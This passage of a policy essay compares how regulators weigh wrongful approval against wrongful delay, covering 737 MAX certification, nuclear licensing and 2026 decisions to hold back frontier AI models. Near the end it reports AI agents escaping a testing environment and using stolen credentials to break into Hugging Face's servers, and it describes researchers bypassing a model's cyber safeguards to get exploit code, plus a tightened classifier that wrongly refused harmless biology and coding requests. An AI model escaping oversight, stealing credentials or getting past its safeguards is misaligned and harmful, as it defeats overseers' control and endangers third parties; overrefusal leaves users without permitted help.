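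The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, so the agency could concentrate on what had changed. Boeing wanted the changes to look small so that pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed that training.

One change was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The system went wrong in several steps:

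1. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.
2. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft did not know this.
3. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.
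4. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The House staff blamed production pressure, concealment by Boeing and conflicts of interest among the engineers acting for the FAA, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises.

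The FAA's behaviour between the crashes is harder to excuse than the original approval. In December 2018 its staff estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash it grounded the MAX later than Chinese and European regulators did. Grounding an approved aircraft requires a regulator to act and admit a mistake, so both omission bias and fear for the agency's reputation favoured waiting.

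### Who was punished after the crashes

Boeing received most of the punishment. Its board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, though he left with about $62 million. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, and most of the money went to its airline customers. Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, the company's former chief technical pilot, with misleading the agency, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

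No FAA official appears to have lost a job over the approval. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety during both crashes, still held that position when the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in September 2020. The agency and Boeing suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. This defence may have protected individual officials, since it is hard to dismiss someone for following the rules. The House staff, however, concluded that the rules needed changing because a deadly aircraft could satisfy them.

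Congress changed them that December, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the people a manufacturer puts in its delegated unit, and it can fine a supervisor who interferes with their work. It must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of critical new features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Congress also barred the FAA from paying its employees bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules. In the threshold model, these rules raised the penalty for wrongful approval and removed one of the rewards for speed.

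### Whether aircraft certification slowed

The time from an aircraft's first flight to its certification rose enormously:

| Aircraft | First flight | FAA certification | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 777 | June 1994 | April 1995 | 10 months |
| 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months |
| 737 MAX 9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 months |
| 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
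| 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| 777X | January 2020 | Not certified by late November 2026 | Nearly 7 years so far |

The MAX 7 and MAX 10 are shorter and longer versions of an aircraft that was already flying, so their designs were not seven or eight times harder to assess. But the dates don't show how much of the extra time came from a more cautious regulator. Boeing spent much of 2019 and 2020 fixing the grounded MAX 8 and 9, and then the pandemic sharply reduced air travel.

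Airbus is a rough comparison. A long-range version of its A321neo took about eight months from first flight to certification in 2018. A later one, the A321XLR, took 25 months, from 2022 to 2024, partly because regulators worried about fire around a new fuel tank. Certification seems to have slowed for Airbus too, but Boeing's delays were several times longer.

The FAA's caution and Boeing's mistakes combined to delay certification of the MAX 7. The engine's anti-ice system could overheat the inlet in dry air and weaken the structure around it. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the aircraft before a permanent fix was ready. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and the panel was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but Boeing withdrew its request within the month.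 The FAA (2026) says it approved the MAX 7 only after Boeing had redesigned the system and changed the flight-control software and pilot alerts.

The MAX 8 and 9 had the same anti-ice fault, and they kept flying under an instruction for pilots to limit their use of the system. Airlines that couldn't get a MAX 7 could fly those aircraft instead, so holding it back reduced the risk to passengers less than it might seem. There is a good reason to treat the aircraft differently, since grounding a fleet is far more disruptive than delaying a new model, but the FAA still demanded more safety from an aircraft it hadn't approved than from those it had.

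Boeing's own work held up the MAX 10 until near the end of certification. The FAA cleared the aircraft for certification flights in November 2023, and FLYING reported that Boeing then expected approval in 2024. According to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), the company had finished the flights by July 2026 but only 32% of the safety assessments of the aircraft's systems. The FAA certified the aircraft on October 20, so Boeing completed the remaining two-thirds or so of those assessments, and the FAA finished its review, in roughly three months. The FAA was probably not the main obstacle in those final months, although stricter rules may explain why there was so much to assess.

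Responsibility for the 777X's delay is also divided. Boeing launched the large jet in 2013, and in October 2025 it moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027, at a cost of $4.9 billion. AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* reports that chief executive Kelly Ortberg blamed slow FAA permission for flight tests rather than technical faults. A month earlier, according to DW, he had admitted that Boeing was behind schedule and had a "mountain of work" left.

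The 777X had also had technical faults. In 2021 the FAA refused to let Boeing begin certification flights, partly because the nose of a test aircraft had moved without the pilots' command. In 2024 Boeing stopped test flights after finding cracks in the parts that attach the engines. An engine seal then proved less durable than its maker, GE Aerospace, had expected. GE redesigned it and in September 2026 was waiting for the FAA to certify the new part, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. In October Boeing still said it would deliver the first 777X in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Boeing narrows Q3 net loss as revenue rises 4 pct* (2026). By late November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay.

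The FAA almost certainly became more cautious, but not necessarily too cautious. Delaying an airliner costs airlines and Boeing a lot and keeps older aircraft, which burn more fuel, in service. It causes few deaths, because passengers can take another plane. In the threshold formula, the public's loss from wrongful delay is small compared with the loss from a crash, so the right threshold is very strict.

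### Nuclear licensing and the cost of not building

Delaying a reactor can lead to deaths, because the electricity has to come from another source, which may be more dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and inspects those in operation. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought one body could not do both honestly. The new commission was responsible for safety and had no duty to get reactors built.

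In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), accusing the NRC of protecting Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the harm caused by that caution, including pollution from other power sources. As evidence, he said that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those authorised since had begun commercial operation.

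The health cost is real. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated deaths from accidents and air pollution for each unit of electricity in Europe. A large reactor with a capacity of one gigawatt, running 90% of the time, produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Their rates imply the following deaths from generating that much electricity:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for one reactor's output |
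|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.5 | about 190 |
| Gas | 2.8 | about 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | fewer than 1 |

These figures leave out climate change, and modern American plants are cleaner than the European ones of that time. The figures also depend on what replaces the reactor, since wind and solar power cause very few deaths.

Studies of nuclear plant shutdowns link them to health harms from the coal power that replaced them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, closed two large nuclear plants in 1985 amid the tougher inspections that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants replaced most of the lost power, and that babies in the most polluted counties were born smaller. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster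 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

Japan's reactor shutdowns did harm partly through electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that prices rose after the shutdowns, so people heated their homes less and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 such deaths from 2011 to 2014. These victims were at least as hard to identify as patients waiting for a drug, because no death certificate would have mentioned a reactor.

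### How much of the delay came from the regulator

However, Trump's count of reactors is weak evidence against the NRC. Growth in demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s and interest rates rose. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and they ordered none between 1978 and the 2000s. The NRC could not license reactors that nobody applied to build. Some companies may have decided not to apply because they expected a difficult review, as in Carpenter and Ting's model, but the count cannot separate that effect from the effect of the poor market.

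The two reactors that were built, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, suggest that construction was the larger problem. Their owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, so licensing took about four of the fifteen years. An 18-month limit would have shortened licensing by roughly two and a half years. The NRC's rules also slowed construction, for example by requiring a building that could withstand the impact of an airliner. But inexperienced builders and incomplete designs caused many of the delays, and the cost more than doubled to over $30 billion.

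Trump also suggested that the NRC stretches out its reviews because it charges applicants by the hour. This is unconvincing, because Congress sets the agency's budget and the fees mostly reimburse the government for it. A slow review costs the applicant more but doesn't give the agency more to spend.

Trump's criticism of the NRC's radiation rules is more disputed. The commission assumes that every dose of radiation raises cancer risk in proportion to its size, an assumption Trump called unscientific. The US National Academies endorsed it in 2006 as the best reading of the evidence, and a 2023 study of over 300,000 nuclear workers also found that cancer deaths rose with dose. The risk from very small doses remains uncertain. Even if the assumption is right, a rule can require spending more to prevent a tiny dose than the harm avoided is worth.

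### Why strict standards may have kept the industry alive

Defenders of the NRC argue that people accept reactors near their homes only because they trust an independent regulator to check them. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the commission from 2012 to 2014, has warned that a regulator under political and industry control makes an accident more likely. Japan's experience supports her warning. Its nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima disaster partly on collusion between them. Japan then shut down all its reactors, and most had not restarted fourteen years later.

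A wrongful approval can therefore lead to the closure of other, safe reactors. In the earlier example, with a loss of 100 from wrongful approval and 25 from wrongful delay, the right approval threshold was 20%. If an accident would also close other plants, adding a loss of 300, the threshold falls to 25/425, or about 6%. A certifier who cared only about keeping nuclear power going might be very strict even without fearing blame. This reasoning assumes that governments will overreact to an accident, as Germany arguably did.

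American reactors also became much more productive under the stricter regime, going from less than 60% of capacity around 1980 to about 90% from the early 2000s. After Three Mile Island, utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants because they realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. Safety standards can't take all the credit, since Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that selling plants to specialised companies in deregulated markets also raised output. But strict regulation clearly did not prevent existing plants from running well, and it may have done more harm by discouraging new ones.

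### Congress and the president push for speed

Congress had already accepted part of the critics' case. In 2024 it passed the ADVANCE Act, with only two senators voting against. The act required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. This was the first time Congress had explicitly instructed the commission to consider what people lose when it denies approval. The act also cut fees for companies developing new kinds of reactors and set deadlines for some applications.

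Trump's order went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one could keep operating. The NRC would enforce these limits by capping its hourly fees, so missing a deadline would cost it money, much as it could cost the FDA. Trump also told the commission to cut staff and to shrink its independent safety committee to the legal minimum. Three weeks later he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a specific reason. The dismissal can't be tied to any delayed reactor, but the remaining commissioners could see that their jobs were no longer secure.

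The commission has since moved quickly, though not always as quickly as Trump demanded. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the scheduled 27. The main proposal for rewriting its rules, a 553-page document, appeared on July 1, 2026, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*, more than four months after the order's deadline for proposals. The commission then completed several narrower changes in the autumn:

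- **Test data.** In October it finalised a rule letting companies use results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor rules under the order. Companies must still identify any differences that could affect safety.
- **Public hearings.** Opponents of a licence can demand a hearing, and these often took years. The commission now aims to finish most within about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting them before its staff complete their review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
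- **Independent advice.** In November it narrowed the safety committee's work to new designs and other important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

The commission says the new hearing schedule leaves its safety standards unchanged. Running hearings alongside the technical review probably saves time at little risk. Narrowing the safety committee's role is riskier, because its members don't depend on the commission's deadlines and are well placed to notice a danger that hurried staff have missed.

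### How long an accident keeps a certifier cautious

Three Mile Island caused no known deaths but affected nuclear regulation for far longer than the MAX crashes seem likely to affect aviation:

| | Aircraft | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Two crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Deaths | 346 | None known |
| Early loosening | Congress waived one requirement for the MAX 7 and 10 in 2022 | The NRC created a simpler, combined licence in 1989 |
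| Later loosening | Boeing regained some inspection powers in 2025 | ADVANCE Act, 2024 |

The 2022 waiver lifted the 2020 law's requirement for a modern system that alerts pilots to faults. Boeing argued that the system would make the new versions too different from other 737s. Congress granted the waiver but required other safety improvements. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives October 2029 as the deadline for airlines to fit these to existing MAX aircraft. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing certify individual MAX and 787 aircraft as fit to fly, with FAA and Boeing inspectors alternating weeks, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*.

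Aviation probably recovered faster because airlines were always waiting for new aircraft to be approved. They had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s before the FAA approved the model, and each late delivery disrupted a published schedule. In the early 1980s many utilities were also waiting for approval, and the owners of plants such as Seabrook in New Hampshire spent years seeking permission to run them, at great cost. But by the late 1990s utilities had finished or abandoned nearly all of those plants, and nobody applied for a licence to build a new one until 2007, so few companies stood to gain from faster licensing. Pressure for speed grew again when companies with new designs appeared and technology firms began to want electricity for data centres. This fits Carpenter's finding that drug reviews go faster for diseases with rich and organised patient groups.

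After a long run without accidents, people are also tempted to relax the rules that may have prevented them. American airlines had gone more than nine years without a major fatal crash when Congress passed a law in October 2018 that encouraged the FAA to delegate more to manufacturers. The Lion Air crash came 24 days later. In 1998, nineteen years after Three Mile Island, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by about a third unless it eased its demands on the industry.

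Three years after that threat, the NRC's staff suspected that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio had cracks in their lids. They drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but let its owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

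## Decisions to hold back or release frontier AI models in 2026

Congress gave the FDA, the FAA and the NRC the power to refuse approval, but no American agency has an equivalent power over AI models. Even so, in June 2026 the government drove one frontier model off the market three days after its release, and two weeks later persuaded a second developer to keep its newest model from most customers.

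### Who can delay a frontier model

The government's formal role comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary review that works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
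2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing for developing or releasing AI models. The review also covers only hacking and includes no request that developers wait before training a more powerful model.

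Developers got the government's review period for frontier models cut by two-thirds before the review took effect. A May draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing when it abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land links the postponement to objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase most of a developer's lead. Few patients waiting for a drug could get a regulator's timetable shortened this much before it had delayed anything.

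The White House said it had completed the framework by its August deadline, according to a statement quoted by the commentator Alex Goryachev. A few days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed what was still unclear, including which models the framework would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. On September 29 six companies signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves.

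Officials have repeatedly denied that they are building an approval regime. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July, "There will not be an FDA for AI". He thought a central agency would put "sand in the gears", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In early December 2026, the power to delay a model was divided like this:

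| Who | What they can do | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Postpone training or release | Its own decision |
| CAISI | Test a model and its safeguards | The developer's consent, with no veto |
| The NSA | Decide which models the voluntary review covers | The June executive order |
| The White House | Ask a developer to limit a release | None that binds the developer |
| The Commerce Department | Restrict foreigners' access to a model | Export controls |

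Export controls are the only compulsory power in the table, and Congress designed them to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals rather than to certify products.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who would use it for defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before the launch.

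Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. After the government learned of the researchers' report, it sent Anthropic an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring foreign nationals from using either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models on. It had made Fable available three days earlier to what it described as hundreds of millions of people.

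Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the Amazon report mattered. The researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the second task to eight other models, including its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The government never published its reasons. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials supplied only verbal evidence.

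Anthropic could challenge the order in public, as companies do in Leaver's model, because it had a finished product and could compare that product with rival ones.

Anthropic's results do not show whether the officials were wrong to act on June 12. Suppose that losing Fable for under three weeks did the public 1 unit of harm and a serious cyberattack would have done 100. Suspending the model while investigating would then have been worthwhile if it had more than about a 1% chance of preventing such an attack. Officials who had just heard of the report might reasonably have thought the chance was that high. But however easy Fable's safeguards were to bypass, suspending it could prevent an attack only if attackers could not carry it out equally well with models already on sale.

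Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging such weaknesses, which would have helped here. It rates a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique scored very low on the first measure. The company is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the firms writing it will also have their own products graded on it.

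### Who lost access and who complained

The victims of this delay were easy to identify. Users had tried Fable and then lost it, businesses had started to build on it, and security teams using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems could say exactly what they were missing. The people the suspension might have protected were unknown, because the attacks on them had not happened. The FDA's critics describe the reverse, where the victims of delay are the ones who are hard to identify.

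Anthropic was also well placed to press its case. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had filed to sell shares to the public. The government's power to switch off its products at any time seriously threatened that sale. Anthropic therefore had reason both to fight officials and to placate them, and it objected in public while negotiating in private.

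Established users of Mythos, many of them large organisations, regained access before the public did. Carpenter found the same advantage for well-organised patients in drug reviews. This order also made sense for security, because the government knew who these users were and they were the least likely to misuse the model.

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards in response to the ban. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Like a certifier, a classifier can wrongly allow something or wrongly refuse it. Anthropic maintained that the Amazon technique had produced only routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also block more harmless coding requests. To get Fable back on sale, the company accepted more wrongful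 refusals in order to prevent something it considered harmless. The FDA's critics say regulators behave this way, although Anthropic was responding to a ban rather than to public blame.

Within days, some users complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

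The Commerce Department may also have been divided. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that officials above them had found inadequate. The FDA's first reviewers of the melanoma drug RP1 were in a similar position.

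Critics of the suspension mostly objected to how the government had imposed it. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if models were withdrawn over narrow weaknesses as a general rule, no developer could release anything. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the voluntary review "a licensing system in disguise". He also dislikes the FDA's approach, but thinks the White House's may be worse, because the FDA must give technical reasons and answer to Congress, whereas nobody outside the White House knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

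Londoño also concluded that companies refusing the voluntary tests could expect retaliation. Fable is a poor example of this, because Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* also asked for predictable rules, and discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. None of these critics objected to the government letting the models return, although Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a much broader way past the safeguards. If that leads to a serious attack, the officials behind the June 30 decision will be easier to blame than they would have been for keeping Fable off the market a month longer.

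### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*) on June 26, but made clear that it would have preferred a normal release.

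CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told reporters that the government had given the company the go-ahead. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the first customers got access.

The White House denied having approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The official had a legal reason to say this, since Trump's order disclaims any power to license models. But the denial also makes it easier to avoid blame. If GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster, the White House could have said that OpenAI chose to release it, and it could have called the delay OpenAI's choice too.

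A certifier who makes requests by telephone has less to fear from wrongful approval or wrongful delay than the FDA does. An FDA approval carries the signature of the official responsible, and the agency publishes much of its reasoning. A telephone request leaves much less of a record. If this informality reduces the blame for both errors equally, the approval threshold stays the same, though officials may take less care over each decision.

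OpenAI probably agreed partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic. Amodei had reportedly resisted a request and then received an order, so OpenAI could guess what might happen if it refused. It may also have wanted good relations with the government for other reasons, or shared some of the government's security concerns.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

Both government interventions concerned existing models. In the only 2026 case involving a scaling decision, the developer itself chose to delay. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues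 the goals its makers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The difference makes sense if he is worried about competitors, because a company that waits falls behind unless its rivals wait too.

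In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They argued that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

A developer deciding whether to train is therefore a certifier with the opposite bias from the one critics see in the FDA. It bears much of the loss from waiting, because it loses sales and its lead, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. In the threshold formula, this means d is high and a is low, which raised the threshold from 20% to about 67% in the earlier example.

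Amodei believes that companies also gain from caution. He says that Anthropic's responsible practices have attracted many recruits, and that he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done this, he writes, those firms take more interest in the same practices. A reputation that attracts good staff would reward careful decisions. But Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and he also writes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, which is a reason to avoid falling behind.

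Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the announcement, according to Parekh, who relays a Reuters report. The company had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before, at $83 each. Drug companies' shares fell sharply when the FDA held their products back, but Anthropic's rise suggests that investors do not treat every delay as a loss. Still, a rise on one morning is slight evidence, and shareholders may have cared more about Amodei's plans for regulation or thought that six weeks would not matter.

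Forecasters who worry about AI risk thought the delay was too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called it a step in the right direction. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. While the large training run is stopped, Anthropic still makes progress through smaller-scale research. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and that the United States should pause AI research while it tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

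Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A reader who was more impressed, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was taking other costly steps, such as moving researchers from improving its models to making them safer.

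These writers argued about whether the delay was long enough, while Fable's users in June had complained about losing something they were using. This contrast is what we would expect from the visibility argument when nobody has trained the model yet. But the delays also differed in that the company chose only the training delay and kept selling its existing products throughout it. The reactions to that delay also come mainly from people who follow AI risk closely, who would be the least likely to complain about caution.

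### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded on October 8 in an open letter to the company's safety committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI defended itself the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts.

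OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the three had mishandled. Korbak said his managers had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

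The public evidence does not settle which account is right. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people whose reasons for sharing similar information were commercial. If it has, the company was probably enforcing an ordinary rule. The researchers' account becomes more likely if OpenAI has tolerated such sharing.

The dispute also differs from a decision to hold back a model, since neither account says the three had tried to stop a release or a training run. It is closer to the complaints of FDA reviewers in 1974 and 1998, who said their superiors discouraged bad news. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because an employee who isn't sure what the three did wrong has a reason to tell METR less.

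Outside evaluators would then find fewer problems, which makes approval more likely even if no one has argued for it. METR also worked at OpenAI's invitation, so it depended on the company for access, much as the Gujarat auditors depended on factories for contracts. Amodei proposes a law requiring evaluators to work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. They could then look for themselves instead of relying on what staff feel safe telling them, though their independence would still depend on who could remove them.

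### Politics, security and blame

Both government delays happened in the same month, under one president, and over the same danger. Blame is only one of several possible causes.

Political hostility is another possible explanation. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic might have taken the Amazon report more seriously than it deserved. But hostility can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no such quarrel and still had to wait 13 days, although it received a request while Anthropic received an order.

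The officials may also have known things the public did not, since they had classified information about foreign hackers. The models they were dealing with were better at finding software flaws than nearly all human experts. A cautious official with no fear of criticism might have made the same decisions. Distinguishing caution from fear requires knowing whether officials were stricter about dangers that would embarrass them than about equally serious ones that would not, and two cases are too few to show this.

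The escape of OpenAI's agents is a partial test of how officials respond to visible failures. Congress tightened the rules after thalidomide and after the 737 MAX crashes, but the White House responded to this incident and others with the September accord, which relies on companies to police themselves. Most Americans, however, tell pollsters they would accept slower progress for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The comparison with drugs and aircraft is loose, because the break-in killed nobody and its main victim was another technology company. The agents also escaped during testing, so officials had not approved a release that they could regret.

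It is even harder to judge whether the government was too cautious in June. It published no approval threshold for Fable or GPT-5.6 and did not estimate the harm the delays caused or the attacks they might have prevented. The NSA's tests under the framework are also classified, so even after many more reviews, outsiders may learn only how long each model's release was delayed.

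## Whether catastrophic stakes reverse the bias

A certifier deciding whether to approve an AI model that might kill everyone should require far stronger evidence of safety than the FDA requires for a drug. But fear of blame may not make an official ask for it. The possibility of catastrophe greatly lowers the highest probability of harm at which approval would serve the public, but it may lower the highest probability the official would accept by much less.

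### One decision and three thresholds

Suppose a certifier must either let a developer train a more powerful model now or make it wait a year. If the model would have been safe, 1 million people die because new cures arrive a year late. If the model is dangerous, training it kills all 8 billion people alive. The threshold formula, D / (D + H), gives 1 million divided by 8,001 million. The certifier should therefore approve only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 8,000.

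Blame could push the certifier either way:

| What the certifier feels | Weight on delay | Weight on catastrophe | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses in full | 1 million | 8 billion | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% of the delay and all of the catastrophe | 10,000 | 8 billion | about 1 in 800,000 |
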